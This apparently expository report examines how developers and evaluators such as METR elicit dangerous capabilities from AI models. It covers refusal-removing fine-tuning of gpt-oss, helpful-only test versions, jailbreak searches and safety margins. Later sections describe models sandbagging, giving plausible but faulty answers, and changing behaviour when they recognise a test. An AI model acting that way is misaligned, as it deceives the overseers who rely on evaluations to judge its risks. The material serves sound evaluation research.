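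Che and colleagues got similar results for refusals on nine versions of the same Llama model, where fine-tuning generally did better than prompts. Nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. All of this evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and the 64 out of 65 result may not carry over to a much larger one.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Wallace and colleagues applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights. Anyone could retrain the model after release, so testing only the version that refuses would have missed the main threat. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

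One study trained a version of its model only to stop refusing. That version's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. The study also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology, using web browsing, and at hacking, using a terminal. Comparing these with the version that only stopped refusing shows how much of any gain came from removing refusals and how much from the extra training and tools.

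In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. The final model answered written questions very well but still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. In hacking, the training made little difference because the original model never refused these tasks and its failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. No version solved any of the more realistic network exercises without hints.

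Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold.

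Both scores in this comparison are lower bounds. A lower score for gpt-oss does not by itself place it below the threshold, because better methods might have raised the score. The researchers put much more effort into gpt-oss than into the other models, which makes it more believable that a model that still outscored it was stronger. But they acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might add back some of the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

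The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method during the study and made 17 recommendations. One was to report how many failures came from refusal and how many from lack of capability, and OpenAI responded by publishing results for the version trained only to stop refusing. Another was to check a test of protocol errors more thoroughly, and an earlier version of that test turned out to have overstated performance.

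OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for the "High" threshold. It told METR that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores and the decision, but can't check whether the decision follows from the scores. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

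### Current practice

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes biology tests that used different versions of the model. Refusals had lowered the scores in red-teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests about known weapons, so several of the reported results come from an earlier helpful-only version. The automated tests about novel weapons used the final version. Participants in the trials generally had a model with extended reasoning, web search and research tools.

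The card is less clear about which version produced which score. According to the summary at the start of the risk chapter, all the evaluations ran on the final version, which seems to contradict the later description. The earlier version could have scored lower than the final one because it had received less training, or higher because it was less likely to refuse.

Small changes to a test can also reorder models. After Anthropic updated its virology test to allow for newer reasoning settings, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old test, Opus 5 had been ahead, 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, and the reversal shows that a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

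Elicitation results also depend on who is using the model. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, and that Anthropic's own science fellows had to draw on their expertise to ask useful questions. A trial with unskilled users may therefore accurately show what such users could do with the model but understate the model's knowledge.

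For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again uses a helpful-only version to measure capability at influence campaigns. That version was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Separate tests of coding and computer-use agents found that the ordinary Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests left out Anthropic's extra production safeguards, so they measured only the model's own refusals.

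Some of the most important judgements still follow no published rule. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan biological research. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but asks what number would have counted as crossing it. The teams also reported serious problems with the software around the model, so some of its weaknesses in the exercise may have been due to under-elicitation.

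OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found that the system card for that model, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, revealed relatively little by comparison.

In June 2026, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR concluded that it needed harder tasks to set any bound by testing alone. A capability test can therefore fail to give an upper bound either because the elicitation was too weak to show what the model can do or because the tasks were too easy.

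By September, METR was relying mainly on other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, in which it could see the model's reasoning. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again drew heavily on information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. This evidence covers far more than ten days of testing could, but outsiders can't repeat most of it. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it.

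### Models that hold back or notice the test

A model with no reason to refuse might still deliberately perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The arguments so far rest on the assumption that it will do its best. Panfilov and colleagues studied models that answered harmful requests with convincing but faulty text. In a test that marks answers as right or wrong, these models would look merely incompetent.

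One safeguard against sandbagging is to read the transcripts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts, randomly sampled from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Another Claude model looked for refusals, deliberate errors, low effort, or signs that the model had considered any of these. If such a check found nothing, it would show with 95% confidence that the rate of detectable sandbagging was at most about 0.3%. It would put no limit on sandbagging that the grader could not recognise. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will continue to hold, and expects it to fail when it matters most.

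Fine-tuning can check for hidden capabilities without relying on what the model writes. If training on a few good examples raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the capability and was not showing it. Experiments with password-locked models support this inference for simple forms of hiding, but they are weaker evidence for a model that understands the training and resists it, or one whose abilities exceed those of anyone who could write the examples.

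A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to look for this recognition inside the model during simulated conversations. It appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

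The figures come from audits of conduct, not capability tests, so they can't be used to correct a capability score. The possible bias is still worrying, because a model that wanted to appear safe would do worse on tests of dangerous skills and refuse more on tests of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common, and models may be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

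### How much elicitation is enough

No amount of testing turns a lower bound into an upper one. In practice, a developer has to estimate how much higher better methods might push the score, and add that as a margin:

estimated ceiling = best score found + margin for better methods

Suppose a model scores 60% with the help of tools, training and extra attempts, on a test where 80% would be alarming. If those methods added 10 points to the score from the first simple attempt, the developer might allow another 10 for methods it has not thought of, and conclude that the model is below the alarming level. If they added 35 points, a score of 60% would be much less reassuring, because further work on the methods that produced the latest gain may raise the score again.

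One sign of sufficient elicitation effort is that more effort stops raising the score. METR asked OpenAI to plot scores against the computation used per answer. Wallace and colleagues did this for one biology evaluation by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, and found no improvement. But other methods can still help when one does not, as browsing and removing refusals did for this model.

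Prompts can have large effects even for researchers who know the model well. When Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, their standard set-up produced a baseline score well below the one on the model's system card, so they added a version with maximum reasoning effort. None of their ten ways of asking a question was best for more than a fifth of the attacks, so a tester who used only one would usually have recorded too low a score.

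The right number of attempts depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. On a set of professional-level hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts because nobody sees the failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably be detected long before then. The same score can therefore overstate the threat to live systems and understate the threat to published code.

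METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can work on it for years, with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. For such a model, the margin has to cover future methods too, because the developer can't withdraw the weights.

If the margin is too uncertain, a developer can assume that the model has the capability. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 meets the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the corresponding protections. The decision to release then depends on the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues add that such a safety argument should not rely on attacks making a model's answers worse, since this effect, the "jailbreak tax", was small on the strongest model they tested.

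This approach replaces the upper bound on capability with an upper bound on what attackers can get past the safeguards. A failed search for jailbreaks can't provide that bound either. The developer again has to estimate how often the search would succeed if a jailbreak existed, and can do so by running it on a model whose safeguards are known to be weak.
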